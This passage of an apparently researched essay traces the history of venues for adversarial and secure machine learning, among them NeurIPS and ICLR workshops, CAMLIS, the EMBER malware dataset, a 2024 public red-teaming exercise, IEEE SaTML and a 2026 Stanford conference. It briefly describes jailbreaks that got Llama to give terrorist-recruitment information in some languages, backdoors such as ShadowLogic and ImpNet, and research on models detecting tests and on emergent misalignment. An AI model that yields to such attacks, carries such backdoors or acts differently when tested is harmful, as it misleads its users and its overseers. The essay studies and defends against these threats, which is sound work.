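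Some of the workshops' funding came from people worried about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, sponsored the 2018 workshop and the 2021 ICLR workshop. For the latter it recommended $3,000 from its budget for risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures' *International Conference on Learning Representations*. The grant was too small to have influenced anyone's research agenda, but it paid for two prizes and for the conference registration of 25 authors. The topics in the 2021 call for papers included "futuristic concerns about AI safety".

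### A new proposal each year

Organisers propose a workshop to the workshop chairs of the host conference and must apply again to repeat it. In the programme of NeurIPS (2017), the description of a workshop on optimisation begins "Dear NIPS Workshop Chairs", presumably because someone pasted in the proposal.

Most of these workshops asked for papers of about four pages, published no proceedings, and ran on very short schedules. Submissions for the 2018 workshop closed on 26 October, authors received decisions 17 days later, and the talks were on 7 December, six weeks after the deadline. SaTML, by comparison, takes eleven weeks to reach decisions.

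Organisers differed on whether to accept work that had already appeared. In 2017 and 2018, organisers ran a separate "encore" track for it. ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) allowed papers that were under review or recently published, while ICML's *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021) accepted only papers not yet published at a peer-reviewed venue. The same paper can therefore be counted more than once. For example, *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* appeared at AdvML-Frontiers in both 2022 and 2023.

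Young researchers could take on larger roles within about four years. Xinyun Chen reviewed for the 2017 workshop and organised the one in 2021. Grosse and Eric Wong reviewed in 2018 and had become organisers by 2022. Maksym Andriushchenko and Marius Mosbach, two of the Saarland authors from 2018, were on the AdvML-Frontiers committee in 2022. The 2021 workshop paid the registration of authors from Pune, Singapore and Shanghai as well as Princeton and Berkeley (ICLR, 2021).

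Few reviewers, however, returned from one workshop to the next. Only four of the 13 reviewers from 2017 were among the 34 in 2018. Of the 44 reviewers for ICML's *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), one had been on the 2018 committee. Without a standing committee, reviewers had little chance to recognize the kinds of test that had misled them before.

Organisers also overlooked earlier workshops. They wrote in ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* that their workshop "makes the first attempts towards bridging the gap" between security and safety researchers. Two years earlier, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* had invited people working on value alignment, verification and security for much the same purpose. ICLR's *Related Workshops* (2023), from a later workshop on backdoors, lists eight predecessors at five conferences but omits both *Safe Machine Learning*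 and the 2018 NeurIPS workshop.

The surviving record is patchy. The record for NeurIPS's *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers)* lists thirty groups of authors but no titles. For 2023, ICML lists most of the posters again as talks, some under different titles, so counting every entry would give nearly double the real number. Acceptance rates are mostly guesswork. The papers accepted in 2022 have submission numbers as high as 91, which suggests that the committee accepted about 58% of submissions, if few of the numbers belonged to abandoned ones.

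Reviews are even harder to find. The 2018, 2021 and 2022 workshops took submissions through CMT, and the 2019 ICML workshop used EasyChair, both of which keep reviews private. Some later workshops moved to OpenReview, where organisers can choose to publish reviews.

### What "robustness" came to include

In the 2017 call for papers, the organisers told authors to explain how their work related to security, for example by describing an attack model. In 2018, the organisers only encouraged authors to state a threat model, "when relevant". The 2021 and 2022 calls don't mention threat models. Bo Li and Dawn Song were among the organisers in both 2017 and 2021, so new organisers can't fully explain the change.

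Without an attacker, robustness can mean almost any kind of reliability. At the Safe ML workshop it meant designing systems to withstand perturbations, and included adaptation to new conditions and safe exploration, in which a system avoids doing damage while it learns. An important case is distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. For example, a hospital's classifier might get worse after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, even though nobody chose the new images to fool it. A defence against the worst possible small change may therefore be of little help to the hospital, and a classifier that works well with the new machine may still fail against an attacker.

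The meaning of "adversarial" was also changing. In 2022 the AdvML-Frontiers organisers described adversarial machine learning as a method for improving fairness and explanations, among other things, and invited work on "Adversarial ML for good". One accepted paper was about estimating quantities called Riesz representers, where the adversary is part of a statistical fitting procedure. A count of "adversarial" papers at ICML would include this paper, although it was not about attacks.

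In his talk at Safe ML, Goodfellow urged researchers to consider more realistic attackers and look beyond small changes to a given input. Krakovna reports that a panel there recommended something similar. The panel also connected robustness with value alignment, since a system that finds a loophole in its reward, the score it learns to maximise, has in effect found an adversarial example for that reward. Panellists warned that a fix for the near-term problem might not work for the long-term one.

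Papers on language models appeared at about the same rate as at AISec. None of the 53 titles at AdvML-Frontiers in 2022 mentions a language model, but six of the 88 titles in 2023 do, including that of a paper on images that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. In *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (NeurIPS, 2024), the organisers wrote that the field had "embarked on a new era" because of large models that handle both images and text. Other groups also started workshops. In a call for papers on safe generative AI at NeurIPS, Liu (2024) invited work on language models and on training them with human feedback, under the heading of AI safety.

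The rules published by ICML (2024) for a workshop on trustworthy models and agents still limited attacks to small changes, requiring an altered image or text to have a similarity above 0.9 with the original. Attacks scored higher if they made the model less accurate or led it to give more unsafe answers. The similarity requirement suits the second goal poorly, because someone who wants a chatbot to help with a crime has no reason to keep the prompt close to an existing one.

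### Entry to the main conferences

A non-archival workshop paper does little for a career by itself, so its authors usually want to publish it at the main conference as well. That has become harder for outsiders. ICLR 2027, whose deadline was 25 September 2026, limited each author to one paper without an eligible reciprocal reviewer among its authors. Reciprocal reviewing requires people who submit papers to review other submissions, and an eligible reviewer must have an earlier paper at a major machine learning conference or journal.

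A security researcher with five papers at CCS and none at a machine learning conference could be an expert on attacks and still be subject to the rule for beginners, unless the organisers count CCS as a qualifying venue. To make a second submission, he would need a co-author who qualifies. A paper at a workshop without proceedings probably wouldn't help him qualify.

Reciprocal reviewing also affects who reviews the papers. ICLR 2026 required anyone on three or more papers to review at least six, and every submission needed an author who would review at least three. ICML 2026 required a qualified reviewer to be nominated for each paper, and threatened to reject all the papers of any reviewer who neglected their duties. With thousands of submissions, this may be the only fair way to share the work, but it means the reviewers are largely people who already publish there. A security specialist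 who submits only to CCS is therefore less likely to be asked to assess a paper's threat model.

Newcomers also take a public risk. In its 2027 call, ICLR welcomes first-time authors but warns that a typical paper takes far more work than a course project, or than any current AI agent can do alone. All submissions, including rejected and withdrawn ones, stay online with the authors' names. The chairs argue on the ICLR blog that anyone who asks for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand behind the paper whatever the outcome. The policy is hard on a student whose first attempt fails, but it also leaves a record of rejected work, which AISec doesn't have.

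## The record of CAMLIS, the practitioners' conference

In 2017, the year NIPS returned to the subject of attackers, the data scientists Keegan Hines and Hyrum Anderson started CAMLIS, a conference for people who use machine learning to defend companies and governments. They knew of many security and data science conferences, but Hines wrote on his website that the overlap was "sparse and difficult to find". They organised CAMLIS at short notice and still found sponsors, more than a dozen speakers and about 100 attendees.

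CAMLIS offered practitioners an audience of people with the same job. A data scientist at a bank who had halved the number of false alarms its analysts had to read could present that work there, even if she had no new method to offer NeurIPS and no time to write a paper for AISec.

The first programme, still on the CAMLIS website, lists eleven talks and a panel, "From Theory to Product". Speakers covered malware, anomalies in company networks and denial-of-service attacks that send too little traffic to set off an alarm. Some titles, including the one for Hines's own talk on tuning models in parallel, don't mention security. No title mentions an attack on a machine learning model, so CAMLIS seems to have begun purely as a conference on AI for security.

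The organisers soon invited people who studied such attacks, including Carlini as a keynote speaker in 2019 and Papernot in 2021. CAMLIS's *2025 Keynotes* lists 15 keynote speakers from 2018 to 2025, of whom only three were professors or about to become professors. The others included a division chief at the US Army Research Laboratory, the chief AI officer of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and the founder of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

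### Talks without papers

Authors can submit a full paper or an extended abstract to CAMLIS, and either can be accepted as a 20-minute talk or a poster. Full papers then go through another review for the proceedings. According to CAMLIS's *CFP FAQ*, the committee selects papers for the proceedings independently of the talks, so an author can give a talk without publishing a paper.

The first review is double-blind, as at an academic venue, but much faster. In 2025, submissions closed on 4 July and authors received answers by 25 July. Reviewers have little time to check an experiment in three weeks, and the data often belong to the speaker's employer, so they must take much of what an abstract claims on trust.

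For someone with a full-time job in security, an abstract takes less work than a 20-page paper and brings a free ticket, a public recording and the attention of possible employers. A paper in the proceedings is a publication that academics will cite and hiring panels will recognise. The proceedings can include papers previously released only as preprints, which suits company researchers who have already posted a white paper.

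ProblemChild, presented in a 2019 talk, is a system that looks for attacks in the record of which programs start which others. It estimates the probability of a "child" program given its "parent". If Word starts a command shell in only two of every 10,000 cases, for example, that event deserves attention, and the system groups it with related events into a possible attack. According to the abstract from CAMLIS (2019), the authors replayed a 2018 test by the research organisation MITRE and compared ProblemChild with the commercial products that had taken part. Machine learning researchers would have compared it with other published methods, but a comparison with rival products is more useful to a company choosing one. The authors also promised a preprint just before the conference.

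The proceedings came later. dblp's *Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS)* lists volumes for 2022, 2023 and 2024 with CEUR, a free online series used mostly by workshops. For 2025 the editors moved to the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), which also publishes ICML's papers. That year's volume, number 299, has 14 papers in 311 pages.

As at AISec, a few people did much of the editing. Edward Raff co-edited all four volumes from 2022 to 2025 and is first author of the opening paper in the PMLR volume. Two of his co-editors first appeared at CAMLIS as speakers, Lauren Deason in 2017 and Rachel Allen in 2019.

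### The EMBER malware data

Security companies have large, recent collections of malware, which most academics lack. In 2018 Anderson and Phil Roth, both then at the security company Endgame, released data on 1.1 million Windows programs. They hoped the data would help malware detection as shared image collections had helped computer vision.

Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, explain why nobody had released a dataset this large before. Malware is easy to share, but harmless programs are usually under copyright. Labelling a program takes an expert a long time, whereas almost anyone can label a picture of a cat. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus products, can supply labels but forbids customers to share them. It is also somewhat risky to give a million files, many of them live malware, to people who have never worked with malware.

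They solved this by publishing measurements of the programs instead of the programs themselves. For each file, EMBER has a fingerprint that identifies the original and a record of properties such as its size, the system functions it uses and how often each byte value occurs. Code released with the data turns each record into 2,351 numbers that a model can learn from. The test files all date from the last two months of 2017 and the training files are older, because a real detector must deal with malware that appears after its training.

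Anderson and Roth also released a detector built from decision trees and compared it with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They set each to raise a false alarm on fewer than 0.1% of harmless files. Practitioners care about low false-alarm rates because a company that scans a million harmless files a day would get up to 1,000 false alarms at 0.1% and 10,000 at 1%. The decision trees caught 93.0% of the malware and MalConv caught 92.2%. The trees took three hours to train, compared with ten days on two graphics processors for MalConv.

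An older free tool, the Adobe Malware Classifier, wrongly flagged 53% of EMBER's harmless files as malware. Other researchers had suspected that it had mostly learned to tell Windows's own files from everything else. Anderson and Roth thought their result supported this suspicion, though they could not rule out that the tool was out of date.

EMBER had its own bias, because it left out files on which antivirus products disagreed. It counted a file as malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Anderson and Roth admitted that the data were relatively easy. At CAMLIS in 2019, Roth presented a new collection of files from 2018, which he and his colleagues had chosen to be harder to classify. According to the abstract, given in Thinkst's *EMBER Improvements* (2019), they had also removed the worst outliers and reduced duplicates. Roth's slides and video served as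 the documentation for the new data, and later researchers cite the slides as they would a paper.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original EMBER paper has over 600 citations from more than 350 institutions. In a sample of the citing papers, 82% of affiliations were academic. Anderson and Roth, who wrote the original, also co-wrote *EMBER2024*, so they were assessing their own success, though the citations are real. Both were company employees and had posted the original as a preprint, so it influenced what academics studied without a programme committee first accepting it.

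### Evading a malware detector

EMBER also let researchers check whether attacks on small, convenient models would work on larger ones. One simple attack appends bytes copied from harmless programs to a malicious one. The malicious program still runs as before because Windows never executes the extra bytes, but they may fool a detector that reads the whole file. Spammers use a similar method when they add harmless words to a message.

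The security company FireEye described a test of this attack on neural networks in slides for a different meeting (2019). Against a network trained on a small set of files, the attack succeeded more often as it added more bytes. Networks trained on EMBER, or on the researchers' full collection, withstood it. The first network had apparently memorised details of the few harmless files it had seen, and the attack exploited those details. An academic with only a small collection could honestly have reported a serious weakness that a vendor's detector did not have. A network that withstands this attack may still fail against cleverer ones, which later contests on malware evasion invited people to find.

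Joyce and colleagues looked for malware that had already evaded real antivirus products. Their EMBER2024 dataset covers 3.2 million files, including a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious ones. None of about 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected these files at first, but at least five unrelated products detected each file in a scan a month or more later.

They then tested a new detector on different kinds of malware, each mixed with the same harmless files. The score in the last column combines the share of malware the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

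| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Harmless files | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 303,000 | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 303,000 | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 303,000 | 0.572 |

Part of the drop in the detector's performance on the challenge set comes from the rarity of malware in it. With 48 harmless files for every malicious one, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct detections. But malware from the new families was rarer still, at one file in 113, and the detector did far better on it, so the challenge files must also be harder to recognise. Their makers may not have been trying to evade machine learning, since antivirus products also use hand-written rules. Even so, the result shows that near-perfect scores on ordinary test sets can overstate how well a detector works.

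### From malware to language models

By 2025 the conference's subject had widened. Judging by their titles, seven of the 14 papers in the PMLR volume apply AI to security or to running computer systems, six are about the security of AI, and one is about the misuse of AI agents to make scam calls. Four titles mention language models. One of these papers is about detection rules that the models write, and another is about quickly building protection against attacks on them.

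*ShadowLogic: Backdoors in Any Whitebox LLM*, by Kasimir Schulz, Amelia Kawasaki and Leo Ring, is about backdoors that an attacker with white-box access can put in a language model. The assumption of white-box access fits a common situation, in which a company downloads an open model that a stranger could have altered before sharing it.

Several people made the same move as the conference. The CAMLIS programme lists a 2019 talk on large-scale malware labelling by Konstantin Berlin, then at the security company Sophos, and in 2025 he co-wrote the paper on protection against language model attacks. Joshua Saxe, who had published a malware detector with Berlin in 2015, gave a keynote in 2024 as Meta's head of security for language models. Hines, who spoke about tuning models in 2017, co-wrote a 2025 Microsoft report on red teaming 100 generative AI products. These are prominent people and may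 not be typical, but their careers show that someone could become an AI security researcher through work on malware and network data, without spending the intervening years on adversarial examples for image classifiers.

### The red-teaming exercise of 2024

At the 2024 conference, members of the public attacked commercial AI systems in an exercise organised by Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI. Humane Intelligence chose the attackers through an earlier online round, which it ran with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as part of a pilot programme called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA).

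*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the online round, which was open to anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States. They tried to make chatbots break their rules in three harmless settings. According to the instructions in NIST (2025), a chatbot that gave away the ending of a television series represented one that leaks private or dangerous information, a meal planner that ignored an allergy represented failures of personalisation, and a travel guide that recommended driving from San Diego to Honolulu represented confident falsehoods.

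Humane Intelligence invited the 30 highest scorers to Arlington in October. One of them, a humanities PhD who blogs on a Williams College site, described the event in *Red Teaming 2* and found it remarkable that developers must now worry about "a humanities Ph.D. having the skills to break their model". The exercise admitted people for breaking models, whereas AISec and ICLR admit them based on papers.

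The 30 worked in two teams, attacking systems from four companies that had applied to take part. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, an article in The Decoder based on an August 2025 report in *WIRED*, names the targets as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence. The teams looked for failures in six categories of risk from a NIST framework for generative AI, and also had to judge whether the framework was useful for such work.

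Participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Llama, for instance, gave out information on joining terrorist groups when people asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. Participants also found some of the framework's categories too vague to apply.

The figure of 139 is hard to interpret because it depends on when two tricks count as different and on what counts as a failure. Even in the simpler ARIA settings, NIST's annotators could not tell whether a chatbot had broken its rules in 111 of 964 judgements.

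Outsiders cannot check the count because the full report was never released. The blogger from the exercise confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the participants wrote a report on the weaknesses and that it "was never published". The reason is less certain. Unnamed sources told *WIRED* that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

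NIST's part in the Arlington event is also slightly unclear. The Decoder calls the event part of ARIA, but Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom are from Humane Intelligence, refer only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and thank colleagues at NIST. They do name NIST as their partner in the online round. NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025 and a manual for planning similar evaluations in September 2026.

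Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises bring in people whom company red teams lack and give small developers testing they could not otherwise afford. Both benefits are plausible, but the paper gives no count of the flaws found at CAMLIS and no comparison with a company's own team. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the varied backgrounds of the 30 participants and how much from choosing the best of 457.

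### CAMLIS Red and the cost of taking part

Kennedy and colleagues presented their paper at CAMLIS Red, a one-day workshop that the organisers added on 24 October 2025. It was for people who had deployed AI in security, for instance to detect threats or to help a company's defenders or its own testers. Speakers could have 15 or 20 minutes. The organisers wanted "operational field notes over research-motivated experiments", a stronger preference for people with a system in use than at the main conference.

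The main conference is open to a wider group. Its organisers have long encouraged government laboratory staff and company data scientists to take part alongside academics, and people can submit an extended abstract without having published before. Meta, Google, Indiana University and the government contractor Booz Allen hosted the 2023 conference, according to *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security (CAMLIS)*, a listing by CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre.

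GovEvents' *Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS)* lists the price of attending the 2025 main conference in person as $399.99, and CAMLIS Red required a separate ticket. One presenter per accepted paper or poster got in free, but co-authors had to pay. The conference has met in Arlington every year since 2022, which is convenient for people who work in or near the Pentagon, but travel there is expensive for almost anyone abroad.

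CAMLIS's *Registration FAQ* mentions student scholarships and a free live stream. People who watch remotely can hear the talks but miss the conversations. The blogger from the red-teaming exercise made contacts at NIST, CISA, the White House, Microsoft and Meta, and such contacts may help a newcomer's career more than the talks do.

An employer can also keep people out of CAMLIS by forbidding them to describe their work. CAMLIS publishes recordings of its main talks, so attackers can watch them. A company may reasonably not want its engineer to explain how its detector works, although security researchers usually assume that attackers already know. Anderson and Roth give the older example of PE-Miner, a widely cited malware detector. Its makers kept secret many of the measurements it used, some under a non-disclosure agreement, and never published their harmless files, so nobody could properly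 compare another detector with it.

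## The record of IEEE SaTML, a conference of the field's own

CAMLIS gave practitioners a place to talk, but until 2023 researchers had no archival conference dedicated to full-length papers on attacks against learning systems. AISec published proceedings, but it was a one-day workshop that also covered spam and malware. Reviewers at a general security conference might specialize in network protocols, and those at a general machine learning conference might never have had to consider an attacker. SaTML provided an annual three-day conference with formal proceedings and a committee recruited to judge work on the subject.

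### Smaller meetings on the security side

Before SaTML, security researchers had the Deep Learning and Security workshop, which began in 2018 alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. At its first meeting, Carlini and Wagner presented audio clips that people hear as one sentence and a speech recogniser transcribes as another. The workshop published papers, but it depended on a host conference whose main programme was about the rest of computer security. SaTML has not replaced such workshops. IEEE still runs them at the symposium to cover "a specific aspect of security and privacy in more detail", including one on secure AI agents in 2027.

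In May 2018 USENIX, an association that runs several large computing conferences, held ScAINet, a one-day meeting at Georgia Tech. According to USENIX's *ScAINet '18 Program*, seven of the ten speakers worked for companies, as did all four members of a panel on the gap between theory and practice. Most speakers explained how to use machine learning against fraud, bots or intruders. For example, about 95% of the emails that Capital One employees reported as suspicious were harmless marketing, and a classifier could cut the analysts' work by over 75%. David Freeman of Facebook came closest to discussing the security of AI when he asked how a company can stop adversaries from learning its classifiers. The talks had no accompanying papers, so they added little to a young academic's publication record.

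### The call of May 2022

Papernot posted SaTML's first call for papers to a machine learning mailing list on 20 May 2022. His co-chair, Patrick McDaniel, had supervised his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University, according to the Vector Institute's *Nicolas Papernot*. Papernot had standing in both the machine learning and security communities. ICLR had given awards to his work on private learning in 2017 and 2022, and he has served as an area chair at NeurIPS and an associate chair at the Symposium on Security and Privacy.

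The chairs hoped for a "unified, coherent scientific community" that would include more than security and machine learning researchers. Of the eleven topics in the call, only two were plainly about attacks and defences. Four were fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability (how well people can understand why a model gave an answer).

None of those four requires an attacker. A bank's model that turns down good applicants from one district is unfair even if nobody has tampered with it. The grouping still makes some sense, since an auditor looking for bias and an attacker looking for a weakness both probe a model for failures that its owner hasn't found. The steering committee listed for 2026 is similarly broad. It includes Timnit Gebru, known for her research on bias in AI systems, and Been Kim, who works on interpretability, as well as the security researchers Somesh Jha and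 Ben Zhao.

Fairness has since become less prominent in the calls for papers. For 2025, IEEE SaTML put attacks and defences first, gave fairness and interpretability a single line out of nine, and no longer named accountability or transparency. For the 2027 conference, IEEE SaTML (2026) added a line on trustworthy machine learning in cybersecurity. This brings in AI for security, which SaTML had mostly left to AISec and CAMLIS. Reviewers had accepted such work before the call listed it. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) describes a paper by academics and the security company HiddenLayer on five factors that make tests of Android malware classifiers unreliable.

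The 2022 call for papers allowed research papers 12 pages of text, three times the limit at some machine learning workshops, plus unlimited appendices. Like AISec, SaTML also took position papers and systematization of knowledge papers, which could test a research area's "long-held beliefs" against evidence. Position papers had to be at least five pages long and could discuss education or the effects on society, and the chairs promised not to avoid controversy.

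*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper at the first meeting, argues that researchers study the wrong attacker. Its authors include Hyrum Anderson, the co-founder of CAMLIS, and Freeman, the speaker from ScAINet. The separate category for position papers probably helped such work get a fair reading, because a reviewer who asks how far a method improves on the previous one would see little value in it.

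### From Toronto to Munich

| Meeting | Programme chairs | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raleigh, February 2023 | McDaniel and Papernot | – |
| Toronto, April 2024 | Papernot and Carmela Troncoso | 34 papers |
| Copenhagen, April 2025 | – | 1,026 pages of proceedings |
| Munich, March 2026 | Rachel Cummings and Konrad Rieck | Posters numbered up to 123 |
| Reykjavik, May 2027 | – | – |

SaTML has almost certainly grown, though these figures are hard to compare. The page count comes from a bookseller's listing, *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025). At 15 to 20 pages per paper, that would mean 50 to 70 papers. According to IEEE SaTML's *Program* for Munich, all accepted submissions would have posters, numbered 1 to 123. Only 21 papers had talks on the first day, which would make 63 over three similar days, so either about half the papers had only a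 poster or the numbering had gaps. The calls and programmes don't give submission or attendance figures, so they provide no acceptance rate to compare with AISec's 25%.

The Toronto meeting covered most of the subjects in the original call. Wyllie (2024) reports in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* that Jha gave a keynote on watermarks, hidden marks that identify a text or picture as the output of a generative model. He described several ways to remove them, but suspected that large AI companies worry more about forgery. For example, someone could write a damaging article about themselves, add a company's watermark and sue the company. Inioluwa Deborah Raji spoke the next day about auditing AI systems to hold people accountable for the harm they cause.

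Attacks and defences filled most of the last day. One paper presented ImpNet, a backdoor that an attacker puts in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into machine instructions. A company could inspect its training data and its model's code without finding anything wrong, because the backdoor enters afterwards. Security researchers have worried about compromised compilers since the 1980s, and ImpNet is an example of that threat in machine learning.

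Papernot told Wyllie that it was exciting to see a community that had started at workshops and other conferences "now have its own home". Wyllie was his student and wrote for an institute that co-sponsored the meeting, so her article was unlikely to be critical. The company Robust Intelligence (2024) also sponsored the conference and sent one of its researchers. Six months later, members of the public attacked one of the company's products at CAMLIS.

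In Copenhagen, the best paper award went to a group at Imperial College London for *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*. The paper mainly criticizes how researchers test such attacks. If a model's training texts are all older than the other texts in the test, an attack can score well by guessing how old a text is, without revealing anything about the model. Under the rules for the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), the award is for papers that "significantly challenge the state of the art", and the committee evidently thought that exposing bad tests could qualify.

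Going by their abstracts, 12 of the 21 papers with talks on the first day in Munich dealt with attackers, two with privacy and seven with other subjects, such as fairness or explanations. Titles can mislead, as with *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, which sounds like an attack paper but offers a way to explain how models behave. Seven of the 21 papers were about language models or other generative AI.

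*The Feature-Space Illusion*, by François Frankart and colleagues, would have suited AISec equally well. It is about models that detect payment fraud on the Ethereum blockchain. Earlier researchers had let the attacker directly change the numbers a model receives, such as the average size of an account's payments. A real fraudster can change those numbers only by making transactions, which cost money. Frankart and colleagues wrote a program to find transactions that produce the numbers the attacker wants. With only two or three of them, they evaded one type of detector 78.4% of the time, but 85.2% of attacks on another type failed.

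Chong Xiang and colleagues presented RobustRAG, a defence for language models that answer questions from documents they retrieve. It divides the documents into groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers. If the model reads each of ten documents alone and an attacker has planted one of them, the attacker controls at most one of the ten answers. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a minimum quality of answer even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

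### The review rules

SaTML took submissions for its first meeting through OpenReview, which ICLR and NeurIPS also use. By 2025 it had moved to HotCRP, a system common at security conferences. Its rules also provide for "shepherds", who oversee minor changes to an accepted paper before publication, another custom familiar to security researchers.

According to the 2025 call, reviewers judge a paper's relevance, novelty, execution and presentation. As at NeurIPS, the general criteria don't mention an attacker. If SaTML's reviewers are stricter about threat models, it is because of who they are, since the general criteria don't require it.

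In the 2025 call, the organisers encouraged authors to use any suitable tool, including language models. Authors had to describe their use of a language model if it was integral to their method, and they remained responsible for everything in the paper. This rule, adapted from the 2024 NeurIPS call, is looser than AISec's 2026 disclosure rule.

For 2027, the organisers set deadlines for artefacts, the code and data behind a paper. Authors could update anonymous copies until 2 October, three days after the paper deadline. Final versions for papers accepted in December are due on Zenodo, a public archive, by 14 January. Other researchers can use a defence's code to try their own attacks on it without rebuilding it from the paper's description.

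SaTML has also begun to host workshops. The Workshop on Incentives and Contribution Evaluation (WICE) will meet in Reykjavik on 3 May 2027. It will cover ways to measure and reward each participant's contribution in federated learning and similar methods, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Balázs Pejó and colleagues showed in Munich that a participant can inflate its own score, or lower someone else's, by sending manipulated updates to the shared model.

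### Specialist reviewers or a closed circle

When a general conference receives a paper on attacks, it has to find suitable reviewers among people who mostly work on something else. The figures below for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) come from *NDSS’25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025), and those for the machine learning conference come from ICLR (2026).

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviews per reviewer | Accepted |
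|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | about 4 | 27% |
| NDSS 2025 | 1,311 | 167 | about 22 | 16% |
| SaTML 2026 | – | about 125 | – | – |

ICLR's acceptance rate counts papers that authors withdrew or that the chairs rejected without a full review among the submissions. Among papers that were decided on their merits, the rate was 39%. ICLR has over 18,000 reviewers, so two papers on the same attack may go to people with completely different ideas of what a good test is. An NDSS reviewer reads enough papers to develop a consistent standard, but most of those papers will be about other security problems, and NDSS submissions had nearly doubled in a year. SaTML's roughly 125 reviewers are much more likely to know the attacks that a new defence should withstand.

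The disadvantage is that a small group of specialists may review each other's work for years and share the same blind spots. Many members of the 2026 committee knew the field's other venues well. Pavel Laskov had co-organised the NIPS workshop of 2007, Kathrin Grosse and Sijia Liu had organised AdvML-Frontiers, and Sahar Abdelnabi and Dario Pasquini had won awards at AISec. The chairs of the first meeting said they wanted broad representation and might consider it when one author submitted several papers, but this statement no longer appears in the 2025 call.

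SaTML seems open to people outside this circle, however. Of the 21 papers presented on the first day in Munich, 17 had no committee member as an author. Neither of that year's programme chairs had chaired the first two meetings. For 2027, the organisers publicly asked for volunteer reviewers and welcomed junior researchers. But volunteers should have published and reviewed at security, privacy and machine learning venues, so an engineer who has spent ten years protecting a company's models without writing papers would probably not get an invitation.

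Another objection is that fewer people will notice the work. A hiring panel that knows NeurIPS and CCS may not know SaTML. The large conferences also probably publish more on the subject. If only 1% of the 5,355 papers ICLR accepted in 2026 were about attacks, that would be about 54 papers, more than SaTML's whole programme in 2024.

SaTML also competes with ICLR for papers. Its 2027 deadline came four days after ICLR's, and it doesn't accept papers under review at another conference, so an author with one new result had to choose between the two. A student who wanted a machine learning job would have had good reason to choose ICLR, even if SaTML's reviewers were more likely to find mistakes in the paper.

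SaTML is connected to the larger security conferences through its sponsor, the same IEEE body that set up the workshops at the Symposium on Security and Privacy. A SaTML paper may therefore carry more weight with security researchers than with machine learning researchers, who have less reason to know the venue.

### Academics and companies at Stanford

Real World AI Security, a three-day conference, took place at Stanford in June 2026. The programme published by Stanford lists 29 talks and a session of five-minute talks without slides. By affiliation, the speakers were almost evenly divided between academics and practitioners.

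| Speaker's affiliation | Talks | With a link to a paper |
|---|---|---|
| University or public research centre | 12 | 10 |
| Company or independent practice | 13 | 6 |
| Mixed or non-profit | 4 | 2 |

Practitioners were much less likely to have a paper to link to. There was no paper for the talk by two OpenAI employees about real attacks on AI agents, or for the talk by two Google employees about protecting the company's office software from prompt injection.

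In its short call for the Munich conference, IEEE SaTML described the event as one for "leading researchers and practitioners from academia and industry". But all four keynote speakers there worked at universities or public research institutes, according to IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. At Stanford, three of the five were academics. The other two were Nicholas Carlini, now at Anthropic, and Johann Rehberger, who publishes attacks on AI products on his website, Embrace the Red.

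The Stanford conference had a narrower subject. Nine of the 29 titles mention prompt injection and none mentions fairness. But two sessions on safety included research that few people would have called security when SaTML began. Giles Edkins and Joe Needham of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, spoke about how often language models detect that they are being tested. Owain Evans discussed emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

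Some of the academics were also involved in SaTML. Papernot gave a keynote on computer worms that use AI agents, Yigitcan Kaya spoke, and Avital Shafran chaired a session. Kaya and Shafran were both on SaTML's 2026 committee.

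## Repeat tests of published defences

In a repeat test, one team attacks a defence that another team has published, often after reviewers have accepted it. The results help show whether a committee's members would recognise a bad defence, which readers can't tell from a list of their names.

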